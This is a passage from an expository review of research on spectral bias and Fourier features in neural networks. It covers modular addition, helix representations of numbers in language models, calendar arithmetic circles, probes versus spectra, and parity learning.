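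*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, August 2026) argued that the bias favours the main modes of the dataset, the patterns along which its inputs vary most. The paper analysed fully connected networks in the limit of infinite width and then infinite depth, with initial weights chosen so that signals neither die out nor become unstable. In that limit, the kernel is proportional to the matrix of correlations between the network's outputs for different inputs. For inputs of moderate size, these correlations stay close to those between the inputs.

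Their example turns a real number x into many features of the form sin(wx + b), with random phases b and with w drawn from a normal distribution of mean μ and standard deviation σ. The eigenvalue for a wave of frequency ω is then proportional to

exp(−(ω − μ)²/2σ²) + exp(−(ω + μ)²/2σ²)

When σ = 5 and μ = 0, a wave of frequency 1 has an eigenvalue about seven times that of a wave of frequency 10, which is the usual spectral bias. When μ = 10 instead, the wave of frequency 10 has an eigenvalue about 3.5 times that of the wave of frequency 1, so the network learns it first. Combette and colleagues compared the kernel with the correlations in networks 256 neurons wide. The two matched almost perfectly when the initial weight matrices were orthogonal, meaning that they preserve angles up to scale, but with ordinary random weights, the networks' finite size made the match less close.

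Earlier work found similar effects in simpler models. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (2022) describes earlier research on "principal component bias", which showed that the covariance of the inputs sets the learning rates in deep, wide linear networks. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) cites a similar result for linear diffusion models, which learn the directions with the largest eigenvalues first. Kunin and colleagues' stepwise theory of modular addition also predicts that networks learn the strongest frequency in the encoding first, whether it is high or low.

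### Changing the order

Researchers who want sharp detail often change the input encoding. A network trained to give the colour of each pixel in a picture produces a blurry image if its inputs are raw coordinates. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) reproduces an experiment by Tancik and colleagues in which replacing the coordinates with sines and cosines recovers the fine detail. *Dimension expansion for simulation-efficient nanophotonic neural networks* (2026) explains that the frequencies of those sines and cosines control the bandwidth of the kernel, and so how fast the network learns fine detail.

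Rahaman and colleagues had already shown that the shape of the data can weaken the bias. They mapped a real number z to a point on a closed curve in the plane, either a circle or a flower with up to 20 petals, and gave the network the point's two coordinates. The targets were waves in z with frequencies up to 200. The more petals the curve had, the more easily the network learned the high-frequency waves. A curve that moves in and out many times can turn a slowly varying function on the plane into a rapidly varying function of z.

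The activation function affects how smooth the fitted function is. In *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators*, Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used small networks with one real input to reconstruct functions from theoretical physics. The constraints on these functions left infinitely many solutions, but networks with the smooth activation functions tanh and GELU came within a few percent of the physically correct one. ReLU gave less smooth functions and worse results. The lecture notes describe sine activations for tasks that need fine detail, and these reproduce three-dimensional shapes more accurately than ReLU.

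The optimiser can even out the rates directly. Jiang and colleagues studied the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which uses information about the curvature of the loss to change each rate from λ to λ/(λ + c), where c is a damping constant. With c = 0.1, the rates in the two-point example become 0.95 and 0.5, so the difference takes about twice as long to learn as the average, instead of 19 times as long. The related Gauss–Newton method gives all modes the same rate, except those with eigenvalues too small to handle numerically.

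Jiang and colleagues also used these methods to study grokking. They multiplied a digit classifier's initial weights by 8, which makes it generalise late. The Levenberg–Marquardt method shortened the delay but reached lower test accuracy than standard optimisers. Switching from a curvature-based method to a standard one later in training restored the accuracy. The shorter delay supports the idea that part of the delay comes from a period when the kernel is nearly constant, but the lower accuracy shows that getting through that period quickly doesn't guarantee a good solution.

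### Low-frequency shortcuts in images

A preference for low frequencies can lead an image classifier to rely on the wrong evidence. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, trained classifiers on images in which fine texture matters more than shape, such as tissue scans, textiles and ground surfaces. They used a cosine transform to split each image into components from coarse (low frequency) to fine (high frequency). To measure how much a trained network relied on a component, they removed it from the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy. Most of the accuracy came from a few of the coarsest components.

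They then removed those components from both the training and test images and trained networks from scratch. Accuracy improved by up to 10%, compared with 0.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs of everyday objects. The original networks had therefore underused better evidence in the finer components. Şirin and colleagues attribute the coarse components to background features such as shading and camera effects.

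The shortcut reduced accuracy more when conditions changed. Artificial fog, which mainly alters coarse components, lowered the accuracy of the original networks by as much as 70%. Removing the coarse components improved accuracy by up to 40% under fog and up to 8% on photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds. Large pretrained models could also rely on the shortcut, and even those that avoided it were sometimes less accurate than small networks trained on the filtered images.

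These experiments are good evidence that the networks depended on coarse components, but they concern frequency within the image. A classifier can rely on fine texture and still have a low response frequency if its output changes slowly as the texture changes. Rahaman and colleagues' result is about response frequency, so it doesn't directly predict the shortcut. The main-modes view fits the shortcut better, because coarse components contain most of the variation in images.

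### Order of fitting and steps of computation

Spectral bias describes how the function a network computes changes during training, but different algorithms, meaning different sequences of steps inside the network, can compute the same function. The kernel equation contains only the outputs, the targets and K, so two networks with the same starting outputs and the same constant kernel would fit the frequencies identically, even if their internal parts differed.

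The equation is exact when the kernel is constant, but this is also the regime with the least learned structure to recover. The output is then approximately a weighted sum of features set by the random initial weights. Training adjusts only the coefficients of that sum, and the embeddings and neurons hardly change. By contrast, the networks that Nanda and colleagues and others analyzed had developed new features, with nearly all their power in a few key frequencies.

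Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, connect this to modular addition. They proved that to generalise on this task, a kernel method must be trained on at least a fixed fraction of all input pairs, however large the modulus p is. The theorem covers methods that treat all numbers alike, so that renaming the inputs only renames the predictions. Networks that fit the training pairs with a large enough margin relative to their largest weight can generalise from a share of pairs that shrinks roughly as 1/p^(1/3). In their experiments, the network's kernel barely changed until the network had fitted its training data, and then changed drastically. Smaller initial weights could remove the delay in generalisation.

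### Why one-hot inputs have no low frequencies

The key frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' main network weren't mostly low. The lowest was 14, in a range of 1 to 56. We shouldn't expect a bias toward low frequencies when the inputs are one-hot and the modulus is prime, because the order of the frequencies then depends on how the numbers are labeled, which is arbitrary.

We can rename every number a as ma mod p, where m is a fixed multiplier between 1 and p − 1. Since ma + mb = m(a + b), every correct sum remains correct under the new names. For example, with p = 7 and m = 3, the sum 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 6 + 2 = 1, which is also true modulo 7. The renaming only reorders the positions in the one-hot vectors, so the network's task stays the same.

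The frequencies do change, as they did when McCracken and colleagues relabelled the numbers to compare neurons. Frequency k becomes km⁻¹ mod p, where m⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by m. When m = 3 and p = 7, the inverse is 5. Counting k and 7 − k as the same frequency, the result is:

| Frequency under the old names | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency under the new names | 2 | 3 | 1 |

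The renaming turns the lowest frequency into the middle one and the highest into the lowest. For any two frequencies, some renaming turns one into the other, so training can't favour one over another on average, as long as the initial weights come from the same random distribution for every number and the training pairs are a random sample. Any single run still favours some frequencies by chance.

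The kernel calculation gives the same answer. For an infinitely wide, fully connected network that receives two one-hot vectors joined together, the kernel for two input pairs depends only on how many numbers they share in the same position. Call its value κ₀, κ₁ or κ₂ for zero, one or two shared numbers. When we apply this kernel to cos(ωₖ(a + b)) over the whole addition table, the sums over a full cycle cancel and leave

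(κ₂ − 2κ₁ + κ₀) · cos(ωₖ(a + b))

The eigenvalue doesn't depend on k, so the network learns all waves in the sum at the same rate. One account of grokking that Jiang and colleagues discuss therefore can't apply literally to modular addition with one-hot inputs. In that account, a network first learns low frequencies that are common in the training data and only later learns the higher ones it needs for the test data.

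Results from trained networks, including McCracken and colleagues' runs with the prime modulus 89, are consistent with the symmetry argument. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* also found that a trained network's neurons were spread almost evenly over the available frequencies.

When the modulus isn't prime, renaming can't make all frequencies interchangeable, because the general renaming formula that McCracken and colleagues use leaves the greatest common divisor of the frequency and the modulus unchanged. For example, modulo 66, no renaming that preserves addition can turn frequency 11, which has period 6, into frequency 1, which has period 66. Networks may therefore be biased toward one of these two frequencies, but the bias would be toward a period, not toward low frequencies, because frequency 7 has the same period as frequency 1 and renaming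 can turn either into the other.

### Inputs with an order

Low frequency is meaningful again when a network receives each number as a real value, such as a/p. The inputs for 5 and 6 are then close together. Multiplying every number by m would usually separate them, so this renaming changes the task. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) note in *Spectral methods* that smoothness depends on which data points count as close, which isn't always clear for discrete data. They use a different Fourier transform for binary inputs.

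Very high frequencies can be extremely hard to learn from real-valued inputs. In *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic*, Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) trained a ReLU network to predict the fractional part of ax from x, where a is a hidden whole number. For large a, the network's mean squared error never fell below 1/12, which is what it would get by always answering ½. This experiment alone is weak evidence, because each run had only 100 weight updates, compared with 80,000 in Rahaman and colleagues' main experiment.

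They proved that if a could be any of A whole numbers, the variance of the gradient across those possibilities shrinks roughly as 1/√A. When A is large, the gradient hardly depends on the true value of a, so training gets little information about it. They proved a similar limit of about 1/√p for learning x → ax mod p. Networks can still learn modular multiplication when they receive both factors as inputs, because they don't have to infer a hidden one.

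A designer can also give a modular network's inputs an order by encoding each input a as the point (cos(2πa/p), sin(2πa/p)) on a circle rather than as a single real number. Frequency 1 is then a linear function of these coordinates, and higher frequencies change faster around the circle. If p = 113 and the designer instead places a at the angle 2π · 14a/113, frequency 14 becomes the slowest wave on the circle, and the network should learn it first.

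## Fourier features in language models: what they show and what they do not

Language models read text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or short numbers from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 has one token for each whole number up to 520, and Llama 3 has one for each up to 999. Like the one-hot inputs of the small networks, these tokens don't encode the order of the numbers.

A language model, though, learns from ordinary text, where sums don't wrap around at a fixed modulus, so it has no obvious reason to place numbers on circles. Researchers found circles anyway, with periods that mostly match the decimal system. They describe each wave by its period instead of its frequency. A wave of period 10 has the same value at 3, 13 and 23.

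### Addition in GPT-2

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on addition questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". The numbers went up to 260, and the model answered 99.74% of unseen questions correctly. To see how the answer developed, they applied the output matrix to the model's internal vector after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the resulting answer was mostly wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

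They then calculated what each attention layer and each MLP layer adds to the logits of the numbers from 0 to 520, and took the Fourier transform of each layer's contributions over those numbers. The strongest high-frequency components had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For instance, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers when the answer was 108.

Short and long waves have complementary weaknesses. A wave of period 520 that peaks at 108 gives 108 a score of 1 and 109 a score of 0.99993, so it indicates the right region but barely distinguishes neighbouring numbers. A wave of period 2 separates 108 from 109 completely but gives 108 and 110 the same score. For this question, the five largest waves in the final logits added up to a peak at the right answer.

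To test whether the model depends on these waves, Zhou and colleagues removed either the long or the short ones from the layers' outputs, with the boundary at a period of about 10. The table gives the accuracy afterwards:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model's errors fit the roles proposed for the two kinds of layer. When long waves were removed from the MLPs, the model missed by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. When short waves were removed from attention, it missed by less than 6. The MLPs must supply some short waves too, since removing short waves from both kinds of layer did far more harm than removing them from attention alone.

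The short waves came from pretraining. A GPT-2-XL that learned addition from random initial weights had none. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached 54% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs when it started with frozen pretrained number embeddings. These embeddings contain more than waves, so this experiment doesn't show which part of them helps.

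The evidence is weaker for models without fine-tuning. When their prompts included four worked examples, the language models GPT-J and Phi-2 had similar spectra, and 93% and 73% of their errors, respectively, were multiples of 10. All errors by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were multiples of 10, but Zhou and colleagues could not inspect those models' internals. Any method that gets the last digit right makes errors of this kind, including the column addition taught in school, so the errors alone do not show that a model uses Fourier features. The filters also act on the layers' outputs, so they do not show how a layer turns waves for 15 and 93 into waves for 108.

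### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three language models, without fine-tuning them, on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

Their proposal is that the internal vector for a number a is a fixed matrix multiplied by nine quantities:

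a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

They call this shape a generalised helix because a line combined with one circle makes a helix. The sine for period 2 is zero at every whole number, so only eight of the nine quantities matter. They took the periods 2, 5 and 10 from peaks in the spectrum and chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The spectrum alone was unreliable. The peak at period 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but not 361, probably because the spectrum of an odd number of points doesn't include a frequency with a period of exactly 2.

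They therefore relied on activation patching, which transplants an internal vector from one run of a model into another. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the vector at that number with the helix formula's vector for the right one, and measured how far the logit of the right answer rose. For comparison, they also inserted the model's actual vector, a reconstruction from its principal components, and a polynomial in a. These are the largest effects at any layer:

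| Task | Actual vector | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the full effect. It also worked on numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark left out of the fit, while a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect. Removing the helix from the vectors harmed addition about as much as removing the vectors entirely. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix recovers only 66% of the full effect, so the vectors contain other structure that the model uses for other tasks.

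Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix for a + b at the last position, just before the answer. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to this position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. They also fitted the inputs of the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total, with waves and linear terms in a, b and a + b. With these fitted inputs in place of the real ones, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance.

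Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models run the Clock algorithm. However, they could not isolate the step that combines the waves for a and b, and that step distinguishes Clock from its rivals. The Pizza algorithm, for example, also ends with waves in a + b. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B, and they suspect that this model uses additional methods.

Circles may be useful because the number line in GPT-J's vectors is too imprecise for addition. The line is nearly perfect (R² = 0.997), but adding positions along it and picking the nearest number gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, because small errors in position were larger than the gap between neighbours. When GPT-J itself gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. This may be because numbers 10 apart coincide on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10,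 so only the period-100 circle and the line can separate them. Failed carrying doesn't explain these errors, because answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10.

### Days and months

Calendar questions seem a better match for modular addition, because days and months repeat. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They found these automatically using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an internal vector as a combination of a few learned features. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles when adding days or months. An obvious guess is that these models find the month six months after August by turning halfway round a circle of twelve.

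In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested that guess on Llama 3.1 8B and rejected it. The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February.

To locate the addition, Feucht and colleagues trained a small set of directions for each variable, such as the starting month. They replaced the model's values along those directions with values from another question and checked whether the answer changed as if only that variable had changed. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could alter the starting month and the number of months separately. After the MLP, they could alter the result but could no longer cleanly alter the two inputs separately.

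They then exchanged results between tasks. When they moved the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model answered February. Such transfers worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months they worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly. When they moved the result of a month question into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month.

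These exchanges are strong evidence against a twelve-step circle at this stage, because the model kept 9 and 21 apart. Both stand for September and would be the same point on such a circle. The stray 114 fits the decimal account, because Feucht and colleagues found waves of period 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and 14 and 114 are at the same point in every one of those cycles. Even when the model answered wrongly, the transfer produced the correct sum 63% of the time (for example, 30 for 20 months after October), so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

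A circle for the resulting month appears at the last position only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. A circle for the starting month is present throughout the layers at that month's word. Altering this second circle can change the answer because it changes which starting month the model uses, so the interventions by Engels and colleagues don't show that the model adds by moving around the circle. The result for Llama 3.1 8B also doesn't establish what Mistral 7B does.

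Engels and colleagues reported that their circles represent time continuously, which would mean that the points between two days also represent times. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, drew a smooth closed curve through the average vectors for the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B and moved the model's internal vector along it at layer 2. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if the model had seven separate states.

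Clock times shifted the vectors along the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues also found that weekday vectors from natural text formed seven clusters, with few vectors between them, after they subtracted the shift that each context gives to all seven days. Days are discrete, so other circles, such as one for colours, might still be continuous.

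### Partial rules and waves

Some researchers describe arithmetic in language models without mentioning circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that the model uses heuristics carried out by specific neurons, not a single algorithm. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum. Another finds its last digit, using features that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

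Much of this is compatible with the helix. The two paths in Claude resemble the long and short waves in GPT-2. A lookup entry for sums ending in 5 equals 1 at 5, 15, 25 and so on, and 0 elsewhere. Its spectrum has equal power at periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. Ten such entries, one for each last digit, can produce exactly the same functions as a constant plus waves with those five periods. An analyst can therefore rewrite either description as the other, so finding decimal waves doesn't rule out a lookup table.

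The relative strengths of the waves are more informative, because a lookup table needs all five periods equally. Zhou and colleagues found a peak near a period of 2½ in GPT-2, but Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula omits periods 2½ and 3⅓ and still recovers most of the effect on addition in GPT-J. This suggests that GPT-J's number vectors are smoother than a lookup table.

Feucht and colleagues show how neurons that follow partial rules can together produce a circle. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, they identified the 28 neurons that write most strongly to the directions holding the sum, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Switching off these neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the MLP reduced it only to 86%.

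The 28 neurons fall into separate groups, one for each period. The group for period 2 has two neurons. One responds when the sum is odd, and the other responds only when both numbers are even. Each is an incomplete heuristic, and when both were removed, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours. In a larger group, each neuron contributes a vector in the plane of a circle, with a length that depends on the neuron's activation. Added together, these vectors point at the angle that represents the sum of the two numbers.

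Llama's MLPs can also multiply more easily than those in the small networks, because each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, one of them after a nonlinearity. In the calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons received one number through the first sum and the other through the second. One neuron, for example, combined a starting hour that is a multiple of 5 with an interval that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5. In ordinary addition, all 28 responded to mixtures of both numbers.

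Researchers still disagree about how much of the computation follows one scheme. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama 3 8B with patterns unlike those in GPT-J, and the wave formula left about a quarter of GPT-J's performance unexplained. Beckmann and Queloz argue that simple heuristics and more principled mechanisms coexist in the same model, which would fit both sets of results. To distinguish between the accounts, researchers could fit a formula to each neuron's responses to some pairs of numbers and test whether it predicts the neuron's responses to the rest. If the heuristics are independent, there is no reason to expect that it would.

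### Spikes in every system

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked whether spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 are evidence of useful structure. They found these spikes in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in non-transformer language models such as Mamba, and in older word embeddings such as GloVe. The spikes appeared even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

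Round numbers probably explain the Fourier spikes in the counts. If writers use multiples of 10 more often than other numbers, the counts rise at every tenth number. These regular peaks have power at periods 10, 5 and 2, by the same calculation as for the lookup entry, so a spike at period 2 doesn't require anything that represents whether a number is even.

For a controlled comparison, Fu and colleagues trained models of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They then trained linear probes to read a number's remainder from its embedding. They report the results as Cohen's κ, which rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 100%:

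κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

The transformer's embeddings scored 85 for remainders modulo 10, meaning a probe identified the last digit correctly 87% of the time. The embeddings of an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer's, but probes on them stayed at chance, as did probes on the raw counts.

Fu and colleagues tested the probes on numbers left out of the fitting, so the LSTM's failure means that its embeddings have no pattern that carries over from some numbers to others.

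### Why a spike is not enough

Their theorem explains how a spectrum can have a strong spike even when a probe fails. The numbers from 0 to N − 1 are divided into T classes by their remainder modulo T, where T divides N. The total power at period T and its harmonics (T/2, T/3 and so on) equals N times the variance of the class averages. A spike measures how far apart these averages are, but a probe works only if the members of each class also stay close to their average.

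Fu and colleagues build their counterexample from one-dimensional embeddings:

e(n) = A·r + B·m

Here r is the remainder when n is divided by T, and m is n/T rounded down. The parameter A controls the distance between the classes, and B the spread within them. Take N = 8, T = 2 and A = 1, so that r is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. The even embeddings add up to 6B and the odd ones to 4 + 6B. The power at period 2 is the squared difference between these sums divided by 8, which is 16/8 = 2 for any B. A linear probe in one dimension is a threshold.

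| B | Embeddings of 0 to 7 | Power at periods 8, 4, 2.67 and 2 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 1, 0.1, 1.1, 0.2, 1.2, 0.3, 1.3 | 0.03, 0.01, 0.01, 2 | 100% |
| 1.1 | 0, 1, 1.1, 2.1, 2.2, 3.2, 3.3, 4.3 | 4.13, 1.21, 0.71, 2 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 13.66, 4, 2.34, 2 | 62.5% |

With B = 0.1, a threshold of 0.65 separates the even numbers from the odd ones. With B = 2, the embedding is just the number, and even and odd numbers alternate along the line. The best threshold, between 0 and 1, labels 0 even and everything else odd, which is right for five of the eight numbers. With more numbers, the best score falls towards 50%.

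When B = 2, the spectrum has power at period 2 but no visible peak there, because every longer period has more power. When B = 1.1, the power at period 2 stands out from that at the neighbouring period, but the best threshold still scores only 62.5%, so a spike can occur even when separation is poor.

The other half of the theorem covers embeddings with no power at period T or its harmonics. All the class averages then coincide, and a linear probe can't separate the classes perfectly. Fu and colleagues state that it can't even beat chance, which is slightly too strong. Suppose three even numbers have embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers all have 0. Both classes average 0, but a threshold at −0.5 labels five of the six numbers correctly.

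In many dimensions, how well classes separate depends on the direction with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance. That ratio was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. A power spectrum sums over all dimensions at each frequency, so it can't show whether the periodic signal lies in directions with low or high within-class variance.

Fu and colleagues criticise earlier studies, including those by Nanda and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, for inferring modular structure from spectra. The criticism applies to the spectra but not to the ablations that both teams also performed. Probes don't show that the model uses a remainder, and they can also understate the information present. The transformer scored 63.5 for remainders modulo 5, an accuracy of 71%. But the last digit determines that remainder, so the modulo-10 probe already gives it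 correctly at least 87% of the time. The linear probe for five classes does worse because each class combines two last digits, such as 2 and 7, whose representations can lie far apart.

### What makes remainders readable

To find out which information in the text matters, Fu and colleagues kept the transformer the same and changed what it could learn from. All the versions in this table had nearly identical spikes:

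| Training text | κ for remainders modulo 10 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible to each other | 77.2 |
| At most two numbers | 53.0 |
| One number at a time | 45.0 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced with sequences from other texts | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced with a random draw | about 0 |

The random draws preserved how often each number occurs, which was enough to produce the spikes in the Fourier spectrum. For remainders to be readable, the data also needed links between numbers and the words around them, and links among the numbers themselves. Neither kind of link alone accounts for the full score.

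The design of the model and the optimiser, the rule that updates its weights, mattered as well. The comparison included two newer recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2:

| κ modulo 10 | Muon optimiser | AdamW optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

The other two recurrent designs did well, so recurrence itself didn't cause the LSTM's failure. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to four made no difference. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, raised its κ to 39 for modulo 10 and 85 for modulo 2. Embeddings from word2vec, which learns only from neighbouring words, scored 29 for modulo 10.

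Probes could not recover most remainders for moduli unrelated to 10 in the small models, but they could recover some in larger ones. On DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), probes scored 84 for remainders modulo 7 and 92 for remainders modulo 9. A language model can therefore represent other periods, though the decimal ones are the easiest to learn.

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition, and the outcome depended on how the tokeniser split numbers. If it splits them into groups of three digits, a model adding 1,600 and 2,700 must produce 300 as the last group and carry 1. The 300 is 600 + 700 modulo 1,000, so ordinary addition then includes modular addition. Models trained this way on numbers of up to nine digits developed decimal spikes, and probes on them were nearly perfect, with both optimisers.

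When every number and sum fitted into one token, so that no sum wrapped around, the spectra varied with the optimiser and random seed, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, one run generalised to unseen sums and another did not. To test whether the length of the numbers was responsible, Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition using either three-digit or six-digit tokens. Probes could read remainders only from the models with three-digit tokens.

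The number base also affects which remainders become readable. Training on sums in base 15 made remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 readable, while training in base 16 produced no readable remainders. Fu and colleagues suggest that a base helps only if it splits into factors with no common divisor greater than 1, as 10 splits into 2 and 5. Three bases are limited evidence for a general rule, and this one doesn't explain why the base-16 model failed to learn whether numbers are even or odd, since the last digit determines this in base 16 just as it does in base 10.

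In a final experiment connecting the probes to performance, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained transformers on six- and nine-digit addition. The one pretrained on unchanged text learned much faster than the one pretrained on randomly drawn numbers. However, the two had seen very different number data, so the arrangement of the embeddings may not fully explain the difference.

### Circles from word statistics

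Arithmetic isn't needed to explain the circles for months either. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives them from how often words occur near each other. In Wikipedia, how strongly two months are associated depends almost entirely on the number of months between them, so April and June are about as strongly associated as September and November.

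A table of such associations is a circulant matrix, like the one that Mallinar and colleagues found for modular multiplication, and its eigenvectors are waves. Methods such as word2vec learn the leading eigenvectors of a table of this kind, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. If the association falls off exponentially with distance, the wave that completes n cycles a year has an amplitude of

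aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

for many evenly spaced words, where σ sets how slowly the association falls. With σ = 1, the yearly wave has 3.7 times the power of the half-yearly one. The two strongest directions therefore contain a cosine and a sine of the yearly wave, which together make a circle. The faster waves add ripples in the other directions. For historical years, which don't repeat, the theory predicts an open curve, and Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in word embeddings and in a large language model.

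Associations between months are the most direct cause of the circle, but the months still fell in the right order on a circle after Karkada and colleagues deleted all of those associations from the Wikipedia table. They left out "May" because it has other meanings. Many other words carry information about the season. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August". Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the order, while adding number words was not.

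A model that only counts neighbouring words develops the same month circle as one that can answer calendar questions, so the circle is weak evidence about how either model would add months. Llama 3.1 8B has both the month circle and decimal addition.

The theory explains months better than it explains numbers. In a sequence that doesn't repeat, if the association between two items falls smoothly with the distance between them, Fourier power declines steadily from low frequencies to high ones, without peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Those peaks require something specific to decimal notation, such as the frequent use of round numbers or the way a tokeniser splits long numbers into groups of digits.

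## Computations that have no period

Fourier analysis suits modular addition because three conditions hold. Researchers know all the inputs, which are the numbers from 0 to p − 1. A group acts on these inputs, since adding 1 moves every number one place round a circle. The task also respects the group, since moving the input a one place moves the correct answer one place too. Ordinary addition meets these conditions only if we use a circle so large that no sum wraps around. The third condition can fail even on a circle, as with the polynomial a² + ab + b², for which Furuta and colleagues found no clear spectrum. Most computations that networks perform fail to meet at least one of the three conditions.

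### Yes-or-no inputs

Suppose a function has n inputs, each 1 or −1. The group now consists of flips, which reverse the signs of chosen inputs, and its waves are the parities. The parity χ_S(x) is the product of the inputs in a set S, so it is 1 if an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise. Any flip multiplies a parity by 1 or −1, much as a shift multiplies a complex wave by a constant. The parities are the Hadamard vectors that Wang and colleagues predicted for networks trained on XOR.

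Every function of the n inputs is a sum of parities:

f(x) = Σ_S F(S) · χ_S(x), where F(S) is the average of f(x) · χ_S(x) over all 2ⁿ inputs

Take the majority of three inputs. It agrees with x₁ on six of the eight possible inputs and disagrees on two, so the coefficient of x₁ is (6 − 2)/8 = ½. It agrees with the product of all three on only two, which gives −½. The coefficients for pairs are zero, and so is the constant, so

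majority = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

The degree of a parity is the number of inputs it multiplies. The degree of a function is the highest degree among the parities with nonzero coefficients, which is 3 in this example. The squared coefficients add up to 1, with three quarters of the total at degree 1 and one quarter at degree 3. Reordering the inputs does not change the degree, so "low degree" is meaningful here, unlike "low frequency" in modular addition with one-hot inputs and a prime modulus.

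### Learning a parity

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on sparse parities. The network receives n random signs and must output the product of k of them, without being given which k. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets. Different parities are uncorrelated, so a guess that includes two of the three correct inputs is still right only half the time.

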